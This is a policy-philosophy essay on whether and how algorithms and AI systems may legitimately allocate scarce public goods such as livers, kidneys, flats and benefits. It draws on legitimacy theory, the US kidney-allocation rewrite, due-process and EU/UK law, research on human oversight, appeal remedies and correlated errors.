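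A program could pass Raz's test even if nobody affected could see why. Theories of public reason require grounds that people can see and accept. John Rawls held that a state should settle basic political questions on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), the computer scientist Reuben Binns applied the idea to software, arguing that an organisation that decides by algorithm should be able to defend the values and standards of evidence behind the algorithm in terms that all reasonable people could accept.

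A transplant service could defend "Karl would gain more years" in this way, but not a preference for churchgoers. It would also struggle to defend using a pattern in the data that nobody can interpret, however well the pattern predicts survival. Need, expected benefit and waiting time are all reasons a reasonable person could accept, so public reason excludes some bad rules but does not settle whether Ines, Karl or Dora should get the transplant.

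The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin started from that kind of disagreement. In the 1990s they studied how American health insurers decide which treatments to cover, and concluded that fair-minded people would never agree on one principle for rationing care but could agree on a fair process. They called their process "accountability for reasonableness" and gave it four conditions. For each condition, at least one of the systems already described has failed to meet it.

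| Condition | What it requires | A system that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The institution publishes its decisions and its reasons | Stanford's residents did not know how the hospital was ranking them for vaccines |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people would accept that the reasons bear on the decision | Robodebt treated a yearly average as proof of what someone earned in one fortnight |
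| Revision and appeal | People can dispute a decision, and the institution can change it in the light of new evidence | South Africa's grant appeals barred new evidence and repeated the same checks |
| Enforcement | Somebody makes sure that the institution meets the other conditions | Neither Australia's ombudsman nor its appeals tribunal managed to stop Robodebt |

A machine can help meet some of these conditions, because a written formula is easier to publish than a committee's unwritten judgments. Their weakness is that they cover how an institution decides but not who chose it. An insurer or an AI company could meet them by publishing sensible reasons, hearing appeals and submitting to inspection, even if nobody had asked it to ration anything.

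Theories of democratic authorisation fill this gap. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that competence is not enough to give some people the right to govern others, who must grant that right through democratic processes and be able to take it back. On this account, the right to allocate belongs to the public body that uses a machine, not to the machine itself, and extends only as far as the law allows. An elected government ran Robodebt, but the law gave its officials no authority to average people's incomes. Even a clear vote isn't sufficient, since a majority can authorise a rule that mistreats a minority.

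### Rule by algorithm

John Danaher thinks that relying heavily on algorithms threatens legitimacy even when it improves results, though he has also defended leaving some tragic choices to machines. *The Threat of Algocracy* uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do, not one in which computers seize power.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as his example. Staff used to shelve similar products together, so anyone could find the books. Amazon's software instead assigns each item to any free space and plots a route for the worker who fetches it. The workers know this saves room, but none of them could find anything without the software. Danaher fears that governments will end up in the same position. Officials would adopt one program after another, each for a good reason such as speed or accuracy, until nobody could understand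 how the whole system reaches its decisions.

He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. He adapts this argument from the political philosopher David Estlund, who argued that experts do not gain the right to rule just by knowing better than everyone else, because they may be unable to give reasons that other people can follow.

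Danaher thinks taxpayers must be able to examine the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, though not in extremely fine detail. He sees three obstacles: companies and governments keep programs secret, machine-learning models are often hard to interpret, and each new program is built on many others. Putting a human reviewer in charge may not solve the problem, because courts and citizens would then depend on the few specialists who can interpret the system.

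He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedures, and he accepts that a well-designed program might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He therefore weighs the loss of understanding against the benefits of these systems, and doesn't conclude that governments should dismantle them.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to further violations of what the public is owed. The cases seem to support this. Very few kidney patients could follow the branch-and-price method that matches pairs in an exchange, but this deprives them of nothing they are owed so long as they can learn what the solver maximises and trust that it finds the best answer. Robodebt violated the rights of hundreds of thousands of people even though its arithmetic was easy to follow.

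Lazar bases his argument for explanation on power instead of complexity. He thinks that when one group can shape other people's lives and they can't do the same in return, the imbalance threatens their freedom and equality even if the group uses its power well. The powerful must therefore pursue good ends, follow a proper procedure, and have a right to their role. (He uses "legitimacy" only for the procedure and "authority" for the right to the role.) Reasonably competent citizens must also be able to tell that the powerful meet these requirements.

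Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer appoint 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger says he is a constable and orders someone to pick up a wrapper. Even if the computer did choose him, he cannot show it, and Lazar argues that the town has therefore failed to give him any authority.

Whoever governs by algorithm therefore owes explanations to the whole political community as well as to the person refused. For a liver scheme, the service would have to show which law lets it allocate organs, who approved the five-year limit on survival, what records the developers used, and whether an equally accurate model would have picked someone else. It would not have to describe the inside of the model. Britain's service could answer much of this, but a hospital that let a chatbot choose could not, because nobody would have decided how much weight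 a year of waiting should have.

### What if the machine gets better results?

Most people care more about surviving than about political theory. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) write in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that algorithms generally outperform people at forecasting and at making the best decision for a stated goal. Suppose a service could save 50 more liver patients a year with a model nobody can explain than with a rule it can explain. If it refuses the model, it lets those 50 people die for the sake of a procedure, and it is hard to see how their equality as citizens makes up for that. The bioethicist Alex John London adds that doctors already use treatments that work for reasons nobody understands.

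Lazar replies that the same argument would excuse a wise dictator. He also thinks medicine is a special case, because researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing.

The last of these points counts most against using the model to allocate livers. A patient who takes a drug that no one can explain bears the risk but also gets the benefit. When a score that no one can explain sends a liver to Karl instead of Dora, she bears the loss for his benefit, so she is entitled to ask for more than good average results. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, likewise argue that procedural fairness requires explainable systems for allocating scarce medical resources. Judging the model by its results also assumes that everyone agrees on what a good result is. If Ines thinks the sickest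 should come first, telling her that the model adds more years of life doesn't answer her objection.

Still, 50 lives would be a lot to lose for the sake of an explanation. If the gain were that large and well tested, a legislature could reasonably authorise the model anyway, publish the goal and the test results, and require the service to keep looking for a simpler rule that worked as well. Lazar himself accepts that a good enough end can sometimes override objections to how people use power.

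Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, propose a weaker requirement. They argue that it matters more for a system to help people understand why its decision is correct than to be transparent about how it reached that decision. This would be enough for Dora if she only wanted to know whether Karl had the better claim. But suppose the program picked Karl because his file came first, and someone later found that he would gain the most. The justification would be sound, but Dora would still have good reason to worry about how the program would allocate the next liver. Lazar makes the related point that justifying a decision does not show whether the people who made it followed a proper procedure or had the authority to decide.

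Defenders of algorithms also point out that human institutions regularly fail these tests. Seattle's dialysis committee judged patients partly by their social worth, and French university courses often ranked applicants by formulas the applicants did not know. Defenders add that nobody can observe a committee member's thoughts, either. Lazar answers that this is unnecessary, because an institution can report what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had the authority to decide without knowing anyone's private motives.

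That answer works only for institutions that keep such records. The objection is therefore right that a published formula can be more legitimate than an unrecorded conversation between two surgeons. But it gives no reason to accept decisions from either without an explanation. Legitimacy comes in degrees, so a service could replace a bad committee with a program and still have a lot to fix.

### How America rewrote its kidney rule

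The best-documented attempt to give an allocation algorithm a democratic basis is the American rule for allocating kidneys from dead donors. David Robinson, a co-founder of the technology justice nonprofit Upturn, describes it in *Voices in the Code* (2022). He said in a talk for Data & Society that more than 100,000 people were waiting for a kidney, while about 15,000 transplants took place each year.

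The chain of authority is fairly clear. In 1984, Congress banned the sale of organs and told the government to set up a matching system. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit, oversaw it. The original rule wasted kidneys, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), an account of Robinson's research. The rule could give a young donor's kidney to an old patient who would not live long enough to get full use from it, or an old donor's kidney to a young patient who would later need another.

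UNOS began rewriting the rule in 2003. Early drafts aimed to maximise life years from transplant (LYFT), the same kind of benefit that Britain's liver score estimates. A 2008 proposal with this aim would have moved kidneys from older patients to younger ones across the board.

At a public meeting about the plan, Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, was the first speaker who was neither a medical doctor nor a PhD. He had polycystic kidney disease, which slowly destroys the kidneys, and had looked after himself to make his last. He objected that the new rule would penalize him for this because he would be older when he needed a transplant.

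It is a good objection, because a rule that penalises people for staying healthy is insulting and creates a bad incentive, but it isn't decisive. Someone who believes that each person should get a fair share of life could answer that Grawe had already enjoyed years of health that a patient whose kidneys failed at 35 had missed. No survival model can settle that argument, but the meeting at least brought it into the open.

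The next draft, the "20/80" proposal, kept longevity matching for the best fifth of kidneys and gave the rest mainly to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. This would have treated older patients better than the 2008 plan. But the federal government argued that using age so explicitly violated the Age Discrimination Act, and UNOS dropped the age bands.

The final rule took effect in late 2014. It still offers the best fifth of kidneys first to the fifth of patients with the longest expected survival, which is estimated partly from age. For most other kidneys, waiting time counts heavily, and patients who are hard to match get extra priority. (Stanford HAI's summary reverses the two parts.) The rule also counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helps patients whose doctors were slow to put them on the list.

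Robinson credits the public process with producing wider agreement on what was fair. It's hard to say how much the process changed the rule, since patients and government lawyers both objected to the use of age, and the lawyers had the power to stop it. But the process did give people like Grawe a written rule to argue about, so they could attack a specific detail such as a 15-year band. A neural network trained on past allocations would not have given them an explicit number like that to challenge.

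The main drawback was delay, since this rule took eleven years to draft. If a better rule adds half a year of life per transplant, a country that carries out 10,000 transplants a year loses 5,000 years of life for each year of drafting. The compromise also gave up some of the extra years of life that the 2008 proposal was meant to achieve. The people best able to attend meetings were not the worst off. A patient who spends several days a week on dialysis cannot easily fly to a hearing, and someone whose doctor never mentioned transplants wouldn't know about the hearing.

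Even Robinson, who had the documents, saw the system differently after talking with insiders for a few minutes. By Lazar's standard, a reasonably competent citizen should be able to tell whether a system is legitimate, and an open archive of technical papers may not make that possible.

During the decade of consultation on kidneys, people argued about age and equity, but few looked at the boundaries between donation areas, even though waiting times could differ as much as twentyfold from one area to another. A lawsuit about lungs exposed the problem in 2017. Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from just across the border in New Jersey would go first to a patient there, even one who needed it less. UNOS later replaced the fixed areas with a radius around each donor hospital.

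### Does public approval settle it?

An easier way to involve the public is to ask whether people would object to AI making the allocation. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) reports an online survey of 172 British laypeople, conducted in 2022 before the release of ChatGPT. About 69% found it acceptable to use AI in liver allocation, and about 73% said it would not make them less likely to donate their organs. Respondents expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than people, but worried that it would dehumanise care and miss nuances. They cared more about accuracy, impartiality and consistency than about whether anyone could interpret the decision.

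With 172 people, the margin of error on the 69% is about seven points either way, even if the sample was representative. Respondents were also judging an idea, not a particular system. When the researchers tried ChatGPT on the task, it gave inconsistent and sometimes contradictory answers, and some respondents might have changed their minds if they had seen them.

Experiments that make people choose give less settled results. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, about 3,000 respondents compared decision-makers in criminal justice or lending. When a human and an algorithm performed equally well on average, respondents chose the human about 54% of the time in criminal justice and 52% in lending. This preference is real but weak, and a modest gain in accuracy might outweigh it.

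*Ruled by robots* (2024) tested redistribution, a task with an obvious moral side. More than 60% of participants wanted an algorithm rather than a human to decide, yet people rated the human's decisions more favourably. So support for a machine may depend on whether researchers ask before or after people see what it does. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews experiments since 2020 and finds that people are neither generally averse to algorithms nor generally fond of them. People sometimes refuse good systems because they distrust the institution behind them, and sometimes rely too much on bad ones.

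Whether or not a system has the right to decide, public approval still matters, especially for organs, because the public controls the supply. If a new system gets 5% more years of life from each liver but loses 5% of donors, the total number of years gained falls slightly (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975).

But Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues go further and suggest that such support, if other studies confirm it, would give AI allocation democratic legitimacy. This seems too quick, because a survey can show that people trust a system even when their trust is mistaken. Kidney exchange drew few objections partly because few people knew how it worked. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, note a worry among scholars that predictive algorithms may make inequality look legitimate. If they do, that effect could be why people approve of them.

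The respondents' low interest in interpretability is a more serious challenge to Lazar, who wants explanations on the public's behalf. He could reply that people need explanations to check whether a system has the accuracy and impartiality they said they wanted. The 172 respondents also did not authorise anything, because they did not choose a particular rule, had no power to bind the patients on the list, and cannot withdraw their support if the system goes wrong. A parliament could do all three, but it would need to vote on a specific system with its weights written down.

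## What must people be able to challenge, and how?

Even if a parliament voted on every weight in the hospital's rule, Dora could still lose a liver because a clerk typed the wrong number. When a year of waiting earns half a point, she has 12.5 points and Karl has 13. But if she has waited seven years and her record lists five, she should have 13.5. She needs somebody to check the record and move her up the list.

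People can dispute four things about an allocation, and they need different help with each.

| What Dora disputes | Her complaint | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about her | Her record says she has waited five years, not seven | Access to her record, and an official who can correct it |
| How the program applied the rule | The rule counts waiting from diagnosis, but the program counted from registration | Her score, the steps behind it, and someone who can rerun the calculation |
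| The rule itself | A year of waiting should earn a full point | The published weights, figures on who gains and loses from them, and a body that can change them |
| The use of a machine | A doctor should compare the patients | Notice that a program did it, its error rate, and a court or legislature that can stop it |

People can't challenge a decision they don't know about, and transplant services don't normally tell patients each time an organ goes to someone else. People also have to get by while they wait for the result of an appeal. A benefits office can keep paying them in the meantime and a housing office can hold a flat empty, but a hospital has to use a liver within hours.

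One complaints desk can't handle all four disputes, because the official who can correct a number usually can't change the weights, and a court that can strike down a rule may take years to do so.

### What American law requires

The US Constitution forbids governments to take someone's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a welfare payment counts as property for this purpose. New York therefore had to hold a hearing before it stopped paying, because a family with no other income might not survive the wait for a later hearing. The Court required notice with reasons, a chance to speak in person and question hostile witnesses, and an impartial official who decided only on the evidence at the hearing. It considered a written appeal inadequate because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case.

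Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court retreated, ruling that George Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before the government stopped his disability benefits. It weighed how much the person stood to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, the evidence was mostly medical reports, and Eldridge would receive the missed payments if he won later.

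A hypothetical example shows how this test works, though courts don't put numbers on it. Suppose an agency stops 10,000 payments a year, 8% of them wrongly, and each mistake costs a family $2,000. A $20 phone call before each decision would cost $200,000 a year. If the calls cut the error rate to 3%, they would prevent 500 mistakes worth $1 million, so the agency should make them. If they cut it only to 7.5%, they would prevent $100,000 in losses, which is less than they cost, and would fail the test. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that this kind of reasoning leaves out the dignity of being heard.

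The error rate is also hard to know. In Eldridge's case, the reversal rate was 58.6% among the decisions that people appealed to a hearing, but 3.3% among all denials. Neither figure gives the true share of mistakes, because nobody had examined the cases of people who didn't appeal.

Due process law helps much less with scarce goods. It protects people who already have a legal claim to something, and a patient on a waiting list has no such claim to any particular liver. It also doesn't usually entitle anyone to a hearing about a general rule. The Supreme Court held in 1915 that when a rule affects many people, they must rely on their votes for protection. Software blurs the line between individual decisions and general rules, because a fault in the code works like a general rule that nobody voted for. Courts can sometimes review such faults. In 2016 a federal judge in Idaho found that the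 formula the state used to set care budgets for disabled people was so unreliable that it violated due process.

The White House budget office's guidance to federal agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), calls an AI system "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, with or without human oversight. Agencies had a year to test such systems, assess their effects and monitor them. They must also give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

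The guidance has large gaps. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, though the agency must generally publish a summary of the reasons. The memo creates no rights for the public, so a person refused a benefit can't sue an agency for ignoring the memo. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover an American copy of Robodebt's income averaging.

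### Europe's rules and Britain's looser ones

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

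If a rule covers only decisions made by a computer alone, an agency could try to avoid it by having an official sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The same reasoning would probably apply to a housing office that almost always follows a ranking from an outside contractor.

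In February 2025 the court ruled on what counts as a usable reason. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court said she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not.

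Such an explanation is harder to give for a scarce good, because the result also depends on other people's data. The hospital could tell Dora that she lost by half a point and that two more years of waiting would have put her ahead. But if she suspects the hospital overestimated Karl's gain, she would need his medical file to prove it. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggests a solution. When an explanation would reveal trade secrets or another person's data, the organisation must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant can see.

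Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) reported in August that the European Parliament was still considering the proposals.

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right applies when an organisation relies on a listed "high-risk" system for a decision that significantly affects someone, in a way the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems for school admissions, public benefits and emergency triage, and a system stays on the list even when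 a human is involved. The article doesn't require anyone to reconsider the result.

It is also unclear whether people can use this right yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, it formally took effect on 2 August 2026, and the amendments that the EU adopted in July did not change that date. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify these systems until 2 December 2027. A cautious lawyer would tell a client to rely on the GDPR until then. For systems that public authorities already use by 2 December 2027 and don't significantly redesign, the wait could last until August 2030.

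Britain moved the other way on 5 February 2026, when its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains that the stricter limits now cover only decisions that rest wholly or partly on "special category" data, which includes health and ethnicity. A fully automated decision about a transplant would therefore still face the stricter limits, while one about a subsidised flat might not. Since 19 June, organisations have also needed a procedure for data protection complaints.

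These rules mostly help people dispute facts and calculations. People who object to the use of a machine at all have relied more on human rights law. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to pick out possible welfare fraud, because it was too secret for anyone to check and so violated the right to private life.

### Does a human reviewer fix the machine's mistakes?

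American guidance, the GDPR and the British Act all rely on a person who can review the decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and found little evidence that people can provide the oversight they require. In experiments, people often defer to a computer when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. They also judge its accuracy poorly, and their overrides can introduce their own biases. Green also worries that a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Before an agency adopts a system, he would require it to show that its reviewers can catch the system's errors.

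Later work mostly supports him. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2024), about 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI, and they followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. Adding a person tended to help where people were better than the machine at the task, and to hurt where they were worse.

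One encouraging result comes from real child-welfare work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused a tool to show staff some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although they did not know about the fault. Staff had also heard the phone call about the child, which the tool did not use.

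Most of the experiments gave people much the same information as the computer and asked them to improve on its decision, but in a good appeal the applicant brings something new, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter. A reviewer who sees only the computer's file, has five minutes and needs a manager's permission to disagree will probably confirm the result. Agencies could cheaply check whether reviewers catch mistakes by giving each of them some cases with known errors and counting how many they correct.

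### Appeals that doctors bring

Britain's National Appeals Panel for liver transplants, set up in 2011, considers patients who don't meet the standard criteria for joining the waiting list. The patient's transplant centre makes the case to the other six centres, which have one vote each, and four votes are enough to approve the appeal. The panel normally decides within five working days, but in the most urgent cases the centres have to reply within 12 hours.

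| Appeals, 2011–2020 | Decided or withdrawn | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, most urgent | 56 | 52 | 92.9% |
| Adults, other | 83 | 66 | 79.5% |
| Children | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| All | 149 | 128 | 85.9% |

Of the 118 adults who won, 95 had a transplant. Ten of the others became too ill for one, and two died waiting. Of those who had a transplant, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five, compared with about 95% and 83% for routine first transplants nationally. Their median age was only 39, which may explain some of the difference. Still, most of these people did very well, even though the standard criteria would have kept them off the list.

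The approval rate is less informative than it looks, because centres probably put forward only strong cases and the figures leave out patients whose own doctors decline to appeal. Appeals were also rare, at about 15 a year in a country that now carries out nearly 900 liver transplants annually. A successful appeal usually puts the patient on the list, but not at the top.

In the US, hospitals can challenge the score used to rank patients for liver transplants. The standard formula, MELD, misses some dangers, such as a small liver cancer that could spread while blood tests stay normal. OPTN's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board* explains that a hospital can ask the board for a different score and appeal if the board refuses. Nine randomly chosen members then discuss the case by conference call.

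Too many exceptions can spoil a ranking. American patients with exception scores used to gain points automatically every three months, so everyone else needed a higher score to compete. Since 2019 the network has tied most exception scores to the typical score at transplant, which stops them from rising without limit.

### Who loses when an appeal succeeds?

The patients who won British appeals received about 100 livers that would otherwise have gone to other people. Those other people had no say in the appeals, and nobody knows who they were. The panel's voting rule gives them some indirect protection, because each voting centre has its own patients waiting for the same livers.

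An appeal over a scarce good should reopen the file of the person who stands to lose, even if that person hasn't complained. Suppose Dora proves before the operation that she has waited seven years, which raises her score from 12.5 to 13.5 and puts her ahead of Karl, who has 13. If Karl's record is correct, the hospital should give her the liver. He loses something he badly wanted, but he was ahead only because of an error. Now suppose the hospital has also underestimated Karl's gain by a year, so that his true score is 14. He should then get the liver, as he would have if neither mistake had been corrected. If the hospital corrects only Dora's record, the liver goes to the wrong person.

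After the operation, the hospital can't take the liver back. It can put Dora first for the next suitable one, but how this affects other patients' waits depends on who got the liver by mistake. Suppose five patients should receive livers in the order A, B, C, D, E. If B gets the first liver by mistake and A gets the second, C, D and E wait no longer than they should have. If E gets the first liver, A, B, C and D each wait one turn longer, even if the hospital then returns to the correct order. Putting Dora first also becomes hard to defend if someone much sicker joins the list before the next suitable liver arrives.

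English schools can sometimes avoid the conflict. An independent panel can order a full school to take one more child, and about a fifth of the appeals that panels hear succeed. No other child loses a place, but every child in the class gets slightly less of the teacher's time. The panel has to weigh that against the applicant's case. A legal limit of 30 pupils per teacher makes most appeals for infant classes much harder to win.

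| Remedy | Who bears the cost | Where it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved supply | People who just miss out in the main round | School places, flats, vaccine doses | The reserve may be too small or sit unused |
| An extra place | Everyone who shares the good | Classes, courses | Impossible for a single organ |
| Priority next time | People next in the queue | Goods that arrive regularly | The applicant may die first |
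| Compensation | The institution | Benefits, lost earnings | Money can't replace a liver |
| Collective challenge to the rule | People the old rule favoured | Bad weights, faulty code | Often too slow for whoever brings it |

A city that holds places in reserve for successful appeals has to guess how many appeals will succeed. If it holds back 20 of 1,000 school places and 30 appeals succeed, 10 children who won their appeals still have no place. If only 8 succeed, 12 places stay empty for weeks while other families wait.

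Apart from what it does for the victim, compensation gives an institution a reason to make fewer mistakes. Offering the victim priority next time doesn't create that incentive, because it costs the institution nothing. A transplant service could reasonably offer both.

A collective challenge suits complaints about the allocation rule, because people who would lose from a change can take part in the argument. Miriam Holman's lawsuit over the donation areas for lungs affected far more patients than correcting her own place in the queue could have.

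### Who gets to complain?

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals in the US should have a legal right to challenge AI decisions. American proposals mostly focus on testing systems in advance and auditing them as a whole. Kaminski and Urban want these checks too, but they think a system that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular person, who is often the only one who can tell. Letting people contest decisions also treats them as having a point of view, and repeated complaints can expose a fault that the auditors missed.

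Lawmakers creating a right to challenge an AI system's decision can write detailed rules, with deadlines and forms, or set a broad standard such as a "fair" review. They can grant only a procedure, or add a substantive right to win in specified circumstances. A procedure alone may help applicants very little, as South Africa's grant applicants found when their appeals repeated the same checks.

The usual objection to appeals is that they reward people who are confident, well informed and good at writing letters. When goods are scarce, this can make other people worse off rather than just failing to help them. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 people from a well-off group and 100 from a poor one. If 40 people appeal in the well-off group and 10 in the poor group, and 80% of appeals succeed in both, the system's mistake is corrected for 32 well-off people and 8 poor people.

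| | Well-off group | Poor group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 100 | 100 |
| Win on appeal | 32 | 8 |
| Lose the good to someone else's appeal | 20 | 20 |
| Net change | +12 | −12 |

If the 40 goods come equally from the two groups, the poor group ends up with 12 fewer than if there had been no appeals, even though every correction was right. If the good is a welfare payment, the same appeals would leave the poor group with eight more payments.

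This is a strong objection to relying on individual appeals, but abolishing them would leave all 200 mistakes in place. It would be better to make corrections depend less on who complains. Doctors bring liver appeals, so a patient doesn't have to be eloquent, though it still helps to have an energetic doctor. Institutions can pay for advocates and review a random sample of undisputed refusals. When one appeal exposes a fault in the code or the data, they can also search for everyone else it affected and correct those records without waiting for them to ask. That search is much easier with a computer than with a committee's handwritten notes.

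## What changes if one AI allocates many kinds of goods?

Correcting records would be even easier if one system ran every service, because an official who found a wrong date of birth in the housing files could also fix it for the hospital and the schools. A government might go further and give that system broad allocative authority, which is standing power to decide who gets many kinds of goods, with discretion over the rules.

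The systems already in use have much narrower powers. NHS Blood and Transplant chose the formula for Britain's liver scheme, which allocates only livers. For about three years, the formula underestimated cancer patients' need for a transplant. Some of them may have missed one as a result, but the error did not affect anyone's access to housing or school places.

A government could give one AI broad authority over allocation without ever voting to do so. If ten offices, each allocating a different kind of good, bought the same company's model and let it adjust their priority weights, that model would in effect be allocating all ten.

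### The case for a single allocator

Separate offices often hinder each other's work. Take a man who has recovered from a stroke but now uses a wheelchair and lives on the fourth floor. The hospital can't send him home, and the housing office ranks him low because he already has a flat. If he waits 60 days in hospital for a ground-floor flat, and most patients stay for six, his bed could have served ten other people. An AI that allocated both beds and flats could give him priority for the flat. It could also look for the problem Das described, in which decisions that seem just within each service together disadvantage one group.

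Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued for consistency in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wrote that mechanical rules cannot capture messy real cases, that human judges bring in their biases, and that AI is the first technology able to make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". He was writing about courts and did not propose replacing judges, but welfare offices face the same difficulty. Robodebt applied a rigid calculation to irregular incomes, and two nurses in Arkansas could give different hours of care to people with the same needs. A system that understood irregular work and treated everyone who did it alike would improve on both. Today's language models are not this consistent, since one irrelevant phrase can change how urgently they rate a patient.

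After a flood, a single AI allocator could reassign hospital beds, empty flats and emergency cash within hours, without waiting for three departments to agree. It would also have no relatives to favour and no use for a bribe, so it could end favouritism among clerks. But the people who control it might still favour their own relatives or take bribes.

Amodei's essay describes the most ambitious version of the idea, though only as a possibility. He suggests that if human labour eventually stops earning much, AI systems might "give out resources" according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, using judgement ultimately derived from human values. He adds that this and the alternatives he lists have "tons of possible problems". Elsewhere, he writes that governments should not turn their economic policy over to an AI.

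### Should standing in one service count in another?

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that different goods should be distributed on different grounds, which depend on what each good means to the people who share it. Medical care should go to the ill and public office to the qualified. He accepted that some people would do better than others within each sphere, but he objected to people using success in one sphere to gain advantages in the others, as when rich people buy political power.

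Giving one AI authority over many kinds of goods would make that kind of carry-over easy. An allocator that has to compare a flat for one person with a hospital bed for another needs a common measure, and the simplest is one general priority score. Anyone with a low score would do badly in every sphere. Walzer saw a similar danger in the state, because people would fight to control a government strong enough to stop the rich from dominating everyone.

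The spheres overlap more than this suggests. A low income is a fair reason to give someone both food aid and a cheaper flat, and the man with the wheelchair got his flat partly to help other patients. People also disagree about what some goods mean. Some see a university place as a reward for past work, while others see it as a way to train the doctors a country needs.

Walzer's argument still suggests a workable rule: services may share relevant facts about a person, but not how they ranked that person. For example, a housing office needs to know that an applicant uses a wheelchair, but it should not know that the school system scored her as an unreliable parent.

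### The same people refused everywhere

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that turning someone down for a silly reason becomes a moral problem when the same reason shuts that person out of a wide range of opportunities. A single employer or lender who does this does not usually wrong the person, they say, unless the reason is something like race or the employer has broken a promise.

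Models can easily learn such reasons. In one example, a program appeared to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but had actually learned to spot the word PORTABLE, which the ambulance scanner stamped on its images. Patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance, so this worked until someone tried the program at another hospital.

Their opening claim fits public services less well, because people often have a legal right to a benefit and officials owe them a reason for refusing it. But their point about repeated exclusion applies more strongly there. Suppose a million people each apply for ten different goods, and each service wrongly refuses 10% of its applicants.

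| Wrongful refusals per person | People, if the ten errors are independent | People, if the ten errors are identical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 349,000 | 900,000 |
| One | 387,000 | 0 |
| Two | 194,000 | 0 |
| Three to nine | 70,000 | 0 |
| All ten | Almost certainly 0 | 100,000 |

If an AI wrongly refuses each of ten goods 10% of the time, a person is wrongly refused one good on average, whether the errors are independent or identical across goods. But the chance of being wrongly refused all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if the errors are independent, and one in ten if they are identical.

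The shared system spares far more people from any mistake. But a person who loses one good out of ten can usually get by, while a person who loses their flat, benefit, home care and school place together may have nothing to live on during an appeal. Standard fairness tests can miss this because men and women could have the same error rate in every service even if the same individuals suffered every error.

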